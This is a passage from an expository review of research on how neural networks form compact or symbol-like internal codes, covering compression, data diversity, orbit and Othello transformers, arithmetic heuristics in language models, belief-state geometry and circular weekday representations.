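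For some datasets, the smallest networks that learned the task had slightly fewer parameters than memorising the answers should require, so they must have found a solution more compact than a lookup table. In larger networks, the pressure to compress came from the time memorising takes, which fits the earlier argument that training favours solutions a network can learn quickly.

Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, compared how several settings affected generalisation across 384 configurations of a simpler network. According to the fitted formula, doubling the weight decay makes the network generalise about 1.6 times sooner, doubling its width about 1.2 times sooner, and doubling the training data about 4 times sooner. The formula explains 73 per cent of the variation, so these are rough averages, but the amount of data clearly mattered more than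 weight decay.

### A narrow layer for prediction

Researchers can also put compression pressure on a network's activity by passing all its information through a narrow layer. Rajpal and Goodman (2026) tried this in *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*. Their task resembles Schmidhuber's sunrise because the network predicts a continuous signal without labels.

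The data came from six systems of equations, each describing how a point moves through three-dimensional space. One is the Lorenz system, a well-known example of chaos. The researchers turned the point's three coordinates into ten numbers by applying a random rotation, then added noise. The network had to predict the next ten numbers. The researchers trained it on three of the systems under many rotations, then tested it on new rotations and on the other three systems.

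The network's main part was a reservoir of 500 units with fixed random connections. A narrow layer passed the reservoir's activity to a linear output layer. The network predicted both new rotations and new systems when it had this narrow layer. Without it, the network fitted its training data but failed on both tests. Rajpal and Goodman conclude that the narrow layer is necessary for this generalisation.

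The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of narrowness, because the narrow layer was also the only part of the network trained by gradient descent. Removing it removed the learned code as well as the bottleneck. The effect of width also counts against the simple view that tighter compression is better. The hidden systems have three dimensions, but errors kept falling as the layer widened to ten units, the same size as the input. Wider layers did only slightly worse.

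The output layer helps explain why three units were too few. A linear layer that receives three numbers can only produce outputs within one fixed three-dimensional slice of the ten-dimensional space. Each new rotation puts the signal in a different slice, so the network needs ten units to reach them all. Activity in the ten-unit layer still had a three-dimensional form that closely matched the hidden system. The network therefore learned a compact code without a layer narrow enough to force it, and learning to predict may have mattered more than the layer's width.

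The same researchers ran more informative controls in *Invariance before structure* (Rajpal and Goodman, 2026). They kept the ten-unit layer but gave some networks the wrong targets, either by shuffling the correct ones in time or by taking them from a different sequence. They measured how well the layer's activity predicted its own next state, compared with what the reservoir's units predicted individually. In ordinary training this measure fell at first, then rose from about the tenth pass. With the wrong targets it fell and didn't recover. The layer was equally narrow in every case, so the later rise depended on having a pattern in time to learn.

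Rajpal and Goodman's other measure, "parameter-space compression", is about how far the learned code still reflects the settings of a network's reservoir, not about describing the weights in fewer bits. They trained groups of 100 networks with different reservoir settings. A score of 1 means that the code doesn't reflect those settings at all. The score rose from about 0.78 to 0.96 in ordinary training, and to about 0.85 with the wrong targets. Different networks were converging on codes with similar information about the hidden system, and part of that convergence happened even with the wrong targets.

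### Compression that erases memory

A network can't reuse a code it has discarded. Kopp, Pernkopf and Geiger (2026), in *Compression Through Time*, found signs of this problem in small LSTMs that read a sequence and then classified it. The LSTMs' units could output only −1 or 1, which makes the information in their activity easy to measure.

At the last step, the best activity for classification keeps only the class. But an LSTM applies the same weights at every step, so training it to discard information at the end can make it discard information earlier too. To test this, the researchers added an input that marked the last step. On sequences of 150 steps, the network's activity ten steps before the end held 5.2 bits on average with the marker and 3.5 bits without it. At the last step, the two were almost equal. The networks with the marker also learned faster on average, though training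 times varied widely.

Across four datasets and two network sizes, networks whose activity held more information over the whole sequence tended to be more accurate. The correlation was statistically significant in five of the eight cases and never above 0.45. The marker didn't reliably improve accuracy, and on one set of satellite data it made single-layer networks slightly worse. Kopp and colleagues limit their conclusion to networks with little capacity and say compression may help larger ones. They also studied classification, whereas training a network to predict every next item encourages it to keep information until the end. Still, pressure on activity can remove information a network needs for its task, so more pressure won't always produce better codes.

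### More varied data

The experiments so far changed the network or its training objective, but Li and Webb (2026) also changed the data. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, they trained networks from scratch on a small version of the ABA and ABB task that Yang and colleagues had used with large language models. For example, if an ABB prompt contains *fox cup cup* and then *hat pen*, the answer is *pen*.

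They wanted to know when a network forms a code for the rule that doesn't depend on the words. Their main measure was the flip rate.

1. Average the network's activity at the third word over many ABA prompts, layer by layer, and do the same for ABB prompts.
2. On a new ABA prompt, subtract the ABA average from the activity at the third word and add the ABB average. Do the reverse on ABB prompts.
3. Count how often the network now gives the answer that the other rule requires.

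The averages come from many different words, so this edit should work only if the network encodes the rule in much the same way whatever the words. A high flip rate is therefore evidence that the code passes three of the four tests: it is stable across surface forms, works in new prompts and affects the output.

| What varied | Less diverse data | More diverse data |
|---|---|---|
| Number of training examples | Near 0% with 200 | 100% from 100,000 upwards |
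| Vocabulary | 0% with 50 words, 5% with 100 | Close to 100% from 500 upwards |
| Number of rules | 5% with 2 | 95% with 10 |
| Share of words tied to one role in training | Near 0% when all words are | 98% when none are |

The first row is the least surprising. Networks trained on few examples memorised them and failed on new prompts, so they had no general rule to encode. In the other rows, the networks did well on new prompts of the kind they had trained on, and the flip rate showed differences that accuracy did not. The third row is harder to interpret because the ten rules were more numerous and also used longer patterns, such as ABCBA.

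In the last row, some words appeared only as A and others only as B during training. These fixed roles let a network identify the rule from the third word without comparing it with the others. When Li and Webb then swapped the roles, networks with a vocabulary of 100 that had relied on this shortcut failed, but networks with a much larger vocabulary still answered correctly.

Architecture mattered less. When Li and Webb removed several features of the transformer that seem suited to symbols, such as the use of the same feedforward weights at every position, flip rates stayed between about 90 and 100 per cent. A plain multilayer network without attention also reached 100 per cent in all five runs, though it took about twice as many training steps to solve the task. In a second task, where networks had to remember which attribute belonged to which person, greater diversity again led to higher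 flip rates.

These networks reproduced only part of what Yang and colleagues found. They formed a code for the rule but applied it to the new words by a simpler method than the induction and retrieval stages in large language models. Li and Webb suggest those stages may need a greater variety of rules.

### Is diversity a kind of compression pressure?

None of the networks in these experiments used weight decay. They used dropout, which randomly switches off some activity at each training step and may favour some codes over others, but dropout stayed the same while the data changed. So diverse data either create compression pressure themselves or produce symbol-like codes for another reason.

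The argument for compression pressure is that memorising more diverse data takes a longer description. Suppose each word's detector takes 20 bits to describe, and a general method for comparing any two words takes 5,000. Detectors for 50 words take 1,000 bits in total, so they are the shorter solution, but detectors for 10,000 words take 200,000 bits, so the general method is much shorter.

However, something in training has to make the longer solution less likely. The reason may be learning speed. It can't be lack of room, because the network has about 90 million parameters. In the vocabulary experiments, every network had 2 million training prompts, each with four different words. With 50 words, each word appears in about 160,000 prompts, but with 10,000 words it appears in only about 800. A detector for a single word can learn only from the prompts that contain it, whereas a general comparison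 can learn from all of them. The general code would then make fewer errors over all of training, which would make it simpler as measured by prequential coding.

Ordinary prediction loss is enough to explain the effect of fixed roles. The shortcut predicts the answer perfectly when every word has its own role. But when no word does, the third word's identity gives no information about the rule, so only a network that compares words can predict well. Diversity here changes which solutions are accurate, so a network would have to abandon the shortcut even if it had unlimited room and learned everything instantly.

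With vocabularies of 50 and 100 words, the flip rate was low when the networks first reached 95 per cent accuracy, but it rose sharply when training continued far beyond that point. As in grokking, a general code replaced a narrower one, but here without weight decay. The change might reflect a hidden preference for shorter solutions, or the later code may have predicted better, since a network at 95 per cent accuracy can still make fewer errors and assign higher probability to answers it already gets right.

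Li and Webb's best evidence for compression pressure comes from changing the network's size while keeping the vocabulary at 50 words. When a network with half a million parameters reached the accuracy threshold, its flip rate was already 96.2 per cent. A network with 86 million parameters reached the threshold sooner, with a flip rate of 0, and its flip rate rose only after about 6.5 times as many steps. Both learned from the same kind of data, so diversity can't explain the difference. The small network probably went straight to the shared code because it had less capacity for word-by-word solutions.

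Even this comparison changes more than capacity. The small network had 2 layers instead of 12 and needed more training to reach the threshold. A cleaner experiment would train one architecture on the same 50-word data with several strengths of weight penalty and compare the flip rates after equal amounts of training.

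## Can a network predict well without shared symbols?

Li and Webb trained networks on words with fixed roles, and those networks predicted accurately without a general code for the rule. Other researchers have found similar cases in physics, pictures and arithmetic, where a network seems to use many separate mechanisms to do what one shared code could do. Other networks pose a different challenge because their codes are compact and useful but look more like positions on a map than like symbols.

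### Orbits without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that predicts orbits has learned the law that governs them. They simulated 10 million solar systems with Newton's laws and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict where the planets would be next. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in position. For predictions one step ahead, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a forecast that repeated the last position.

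Good forecasts don't require Newton's law, since Kepler predicted orbits by treating them as ellipses. But a network that encodes the quantities in Newton's law (masses, relative positions and velocities) should need only a few examples to learn a new task that depends on them. Vafa and colleagues turned this idea into a test:

1. Make a small dataset in which each answer depends only on those quantities.
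2. Train a copy of the network further on this dataset.
3. Check whether the copy gives similar answers to new inputs whose true states are similar.

They repeated this with 100 datasets of 100 examples each. The copies often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

The researchers also trained the network to predict gravitational force, which should be proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. They then used a program to search for a formula that fit the network's answers. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of answers, and all five were wrong. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The program found the right law all five times when the answers came from a simple method with access to the true state.

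Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it applied a different law to each sample. This conclusion goes further than the evidence, because all five samples came from the same retrained network. If no simple formula fits a set of answers, the search may return a different bad fit each time. The result does show that no simple law described the network's forces.

They found something similar in the board game Othello. A transformer trained on lists of moves chose a legal next move 99.9 per cent of the time. They then trained it further to assign arbitrary labels to boards. It was no better than an untrained network at giving the same label to different move orders that lead to the same board. It tended to treat different boards alike if they allowed the same next moves, which is all that predicting a legal move requires. Even so, the original training had taught it something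 reusable. When they trained it to identify which colour had more pieces, it was right 95.6 per cent of the time, compared with 75.4 per cent for a network trained from scratch.

### Kepler's code or Newton's

One reply is that the orbit network failed because of how it received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, so the network began training with neighbouring positions treated as unrelated. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found that a linear probe could recover position from the trained network's token vectors only roughly, with an R² of 0.86 (1 would be perfect), and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. Without accurate positions, a network can't work out the distance used in Newton's law.

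Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on the coordinates themselves, adding noise to past positions so that the networks learned to cope with small errors. They then varied how many past positions a network could use, and probed for the force on the planet and for the shape of its ellipse:

| Positions available | R² for force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

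With two positions, the force is nearly all that the network has to work out. For a planet of mass 1 and a short time step Δt,

r(next) ≈ 2r(now) − r(before) + F Δt²,

where r is the planet's position and F the force on it. With 100 positions, a network can fit an ellipse to the path and continue it. That also predicts better, because an ellipse fitted to many noisy points is more reliable than a force calculated from two. In this case, lower prediction error went with a worse code for force.

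The ellipse is still a compact code, since a few numbers describe every point on the orbit. But Vafa and colleagues were testing for a different code, and the ellipse would help little with a problem about forces. Liu and colleagues relied on linear probes and did not test how the networks use either code.

### One skull, two networks

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argue that ordinary training tends to produce "fractured entangled representations". A representation is fractured if the network handles one regularity with several disconnected mechanisms, and entangled if mechanisms for unrelated things interfere with each other. Their ideal is a single mechanism for each regularity, separate from the rest.

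Their main example is a small network that draws a skull. It receives a pixel's coordinates and distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Since the pixels are the only inputs, the researchers could also draw the activity of every hidden unit as a picture.

The network that draws the skull came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing which ones would have offspring. Kumar and colleagues trained a second network, with the same architecture but random starting weights, to copy the skull by gradient descent. The two pictures look identical, but the networks produce them differently. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, so the same units help draw both sides. Changing one weight can open the mouth or make an eye wink. In the trained network, the two sides don't match until the output layer, and changing a weight distorts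 the skull. The researchers found the same contrast in two other pictures.

So identical outputs don't guarantee similar codes. Drawing conclusions about prediction in general is harder, because the trained network saw only one picture and couldn't learn from other faces that faces are symmetrical. The evolved network inherited its symmetry from earlier pictures that were not skulls.

The example also shows a limit of the argument from compression. A short description would state the pattern of one side once and reuse it for the other. But a still picture gives no evidence that the jaw can move separately from the rest of the face, so the shortest description might not represent the jaw separately. Kumar and colleagues therefore distinguish a good representation from a maximally compressed one.

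Their evidence from language models is mostly behavioural. GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, correctly added up 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in three out of three trials. Given 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 every time instead of 9. GPT-4 got such questions right, but researchers have to examine its internal computations to tell whether it had one general method for counting or just a larger collection of narrow ones.

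### Arithmetic by rules of thumb

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models, including Llama 3 8B, do arithmetic. On the problem 226 − 68, they found no neuron that performed the subtraction. One neuron was active for subtractions with an answer between 150 and 180, and slightly raised the probability of every number in that range. Other neurons responded to patterns such as an even first number.

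Rules like these can together produce an exact answer. Suppose a second rule favours answers that end in 8, and a third favours those that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The first two rules leave 158, 168 and 178, and of these only 158 fits the third.

About 200 neurons in each of the middle and late layers were enough to preserve most of Llama's performance, and 91 per cent of them matched a rule the researchers could describe. Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the problems that rule covered by 29 percentage points on average, from about 95 per cent, and usually had less effect on other problems. When Llama got a problem wrong, it still had plenty of relevant rules, but together they gave the right answer too little support.

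In Pythia 6.9B, the rules already explained most of the model's arithmetic at step 23,000, the earliest point at which it did well. Over the next 120,000 steps, the model gradually settled on its final set of rules, and no more general mechanism replaced them. But all four models read multi-digit numbers as single tokens, and Nikankin and colleagues note that a model reading one digit at a time might learn a different method.

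### One adder for numbers and months

A later study of a similar model found more sharing. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, gave Llama 3.1 8B ordinary sums and questions about months, weekdays and hours, such as "what month is six months after August?" The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and only then converts 14 into February.

The evidence comes from copying activity between prompts at the layer where the addition happens. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the activity for 6 + 8 into a question about months, the model tended to answer *February*. When they copied activity from the August question into an ordinary sum, it tended to answer 14. The second transfer gave the expected sum in over 60 per cent of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, and never produced a month. Some wrong answers about months contained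 the right sum, which the model had failed to convert to a month's name.

The same 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of those in that layer's feedforward part, helped with all four kinds of question. They fell into groups that track the sum in repeating cycles. For example, a cycle of 10 represents the sum's last digit, and a cycle of 2 whether it is odd or even. Probes trained only on ordinary sums could find these cycles. The researchers used them to change the model's answers about dates and times, but had to make the signal ten times stronger than normal.

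This code is the same for *August* and 8, works in several contexts and affects the output. It is little evidence of whether the network combines symbols according to their roles, because 6 + 8 and 8 + 6 have the same sum.

*Addition in Four Movements (2025)* divides earlier research on arithmetic into evidence for algorithms and evidence for rules of thumb. These may overlap, since a neuron that favours even answers looks like a narrow rule on its own but could be part of a general adder that represents numbers by their remainders. Such an adder can't explain everything Nikankin and colleagues found, because nearly half of the important neurons for each of the four operations were unique to that operation. Both studies used open models from 2024 or earlier, so they don't show how the much stronger models of 2026 do arithmetic.

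### A map of beliefs

A network may have a single shared code that doesn't consist of separate symbols. The clearest examples come from hidden Markov models, systems that move between hidden states and produce a visible symbol at each step. The ideal predictor can't observe the current state, so it keeps a probability for each possible state and updates these probabilities after every symbol.

A simple case repeats three steps forever: produce a 0, produce a 1, produce a random digit. An observer who starts at an unknown point would hold these beliefs about the next step:

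| Digits seen | Next is the fixed 0 | Next is the fixed 1 | Next is random |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The second row follows from Bayes' rule. The fixed 1 always produces a 1 and the random step does so half the time, so the fixed 1 is twice as likely to be the source. In general, if η is the list of probabilities and T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table that gives, for each pair of states, the chance of producing x while moving from one to the other, the new list is

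η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**).

The denominator is the total probability of seeing x, so the new probabilities add up to 1.

In the last two rows, the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The digit after that is always 0 after the digits 0, 1, but has a 3/4 chance of being 1 after the digits 1, 0. A predictor that merged these two beliefs would predict the next digit equally well but the following digit less well.

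With three hidden states, each belief is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. In the example, the observer soon reaches a corner and then moves only among the corners. In other systems, the observer never becomes certain, and the beliefs can form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict the next symbol from such a system (*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, 2024). A linear map from the transformer's 64 activity values to the triangle reproduced the fractal. The map still worked when they fitted it on a fifth of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled which belief went with which input, the pattern collapsed to a single point.

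In a second system, many different beliefs led to the same prediction for the next symbol, but the network still represented them differently. Distances between its codes matched distances between beliefs (R² of 0.95) much better than they matched differences in the next prediction (R² of 0.31), but only when the researchers combined all the layers. The Othello transformer, by contrast, tended to merge boards that allowed the same next moves. However, Vafa and colleagues judged it by what it learned in further training, so its activity could have contained the distinctions without their affecting its answers.

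A belief code stays the same across surface forms because any two histories with the same implications for the future are represented by the same point. It is compact and contains exactly the information needed for prediction. However, it describes the observer's whole state of knowledge at once, without separate parts that could recur in other combinations. The systems also had only three to five hidden states, and the researchers did not test whether the network uses the map to update its beliefs.

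### Splitting the map

The world has many parts, so a predictor would need an enormous table to store the probability of every combination of their states. Suppose it has to track whether the weather is wet or dry and whether the shops are open or closed. The table needs only three numbers for the four combinations because their probabilities add up to one. If the weather and the shops are independent, two numbers are enough, one for each question. For ten independent yes-or-no questions, the predictor needs 10 numbers instead of 1,023.

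Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested whether a transformer learns one full map of several hidden processes or a separate map for each. They ran five processes side by side and combined their outputs into one token with 432 possible values, so nothing in the token showed that it had five parts. A full map would need 242 dimensions, while five separate maps would need only 10 in total. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's activity, and the five maps were nearly at right angles to one another.

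Lack of space doesn't explain this, because the result was similar in a network with 480 dimensions, which had ample room for the full map. Nor does weight decay, which the researchers didn't use. They then sometimes replaced a token with a random one, which links an observer's beliefs about the five processes and so makes separate maps inaccurate. The networks still found the 10-dimensional solution within a few hundred training steps, and only later added dimensions to predict better. The architecture or the way it trains seems to favour separate parts, even when they temporarily reduce accuracy.

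This is the best evidence that continuous codes can combine, since any belief about one process can occur with any belief about another. It doesn't show combination by role, because each process has its own map. The experiments don't show whether the network could apply what it learned about one process to another of the same type, as a language model might use the same code for *cats* as subject and as object.

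Shai and colleagues present their result as an optimistic response to Kumar and colleagues, but the two findings are compatible because the training data differed. The five processes varied independently, so the data contained every combination of their outputs, while the skull network was trained on a single picture in which nothing varied.

### Days on a circle

Language models also seem to have continuous codes. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and the months too. A circle suits them because a single line would put Sunday and Monday at opposite ends. If the days are numbered from 0 to 6, day *k* can sit at

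(cos(2π*k*/7), sin(2π*k*/7)),

and "two days later" is then a turn of two sevenths of the circle. Engels and colleagues argued that some models use these circles to answer questions such as "Two days from Monday is". GPT-2 has the circles as well but can't do the task, so having a circle isn't enough.

In a 2026 study, Feucht and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B represents the days of the week in a circle at the word for the day, but not at the position and layer where it does the addition. A circle for the answer appeared at that position only several layers later, so the model doesn't seem to calculate by rotating the weekday circle.

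*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested whether positions between two days on the circle have meaning. If the circle were continuous, the code for late Monday should lie partway to Tuesday's. Adding a time of day moved the code by at most 6.3 degrees, about as far as adding words like "very rainy" did, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Pushing the code along the circle barely changed the hour the model predicted, but pushing it in a direction away from the circle changed the prediction by one or two hours.

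Moving the code steadily around the circle in an early layer changed the model's output little near each day of the week and rapidly in between. In ordinary web text, the codes also clustered around the seven days and left the gaps mostly empty. The standard example of a continuous code in a language model therefore behaves more like seven separate codes arranged in a circle, which are closer to symbols than the geometry suggests.

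### Would more data unify the codes?

Kumar and colleagues consider whether scale could turn fractured representations into shared ones. A network that had to draw thousands of skulls might learn symmetry once and use it for all of them, but they left that experiment to later work. Evidence on scale from large models is hard to interpret. *From Plato to Aristotle (2026)* compares four studies that disagree about whether different models' representations become more alike as they grow, and examines whether the disagreement comes from how the studies measured similarity.

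In direct tests, increasing the variety of training data has worked better than increasing the quantity. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization? (2025)* found that giving vision networks more examples of the same combinations did not enable them to handle new combinations, but giving them a wider range of concepts and combinations did. This agrees with Li and Webb's experiments on rules, and it may help explain why networks often fail on combinations they haven't seen.

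Training on several tasks can also make networks' internal codes more alike. In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Core Francisco Park (2026) trained networks on geometric questions about 5,075 cities. Different tasks produced differently shaped internal maps, but networks that each learned several tasks developed similar maps, even when they had no tasks in common. When Park later taught the networks about new cities, however, some tasks severely interfered with fitting those cities into the existing map, which limited its reuse.

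Kumar and colleagues doubt that data can solve the whole problem, because examples will always be scarce at the edge of what people know, where a shared code would help most. They propose changing how networks learn instead. *Are UFOs Real? (2026)* takes up that idea with an extra training loss that rewards regular patterns of activity like those in the Picbreeder networks. If shared codes resulted, they would be evidence that training with the extra loss can produce them, not that prediction alone can.
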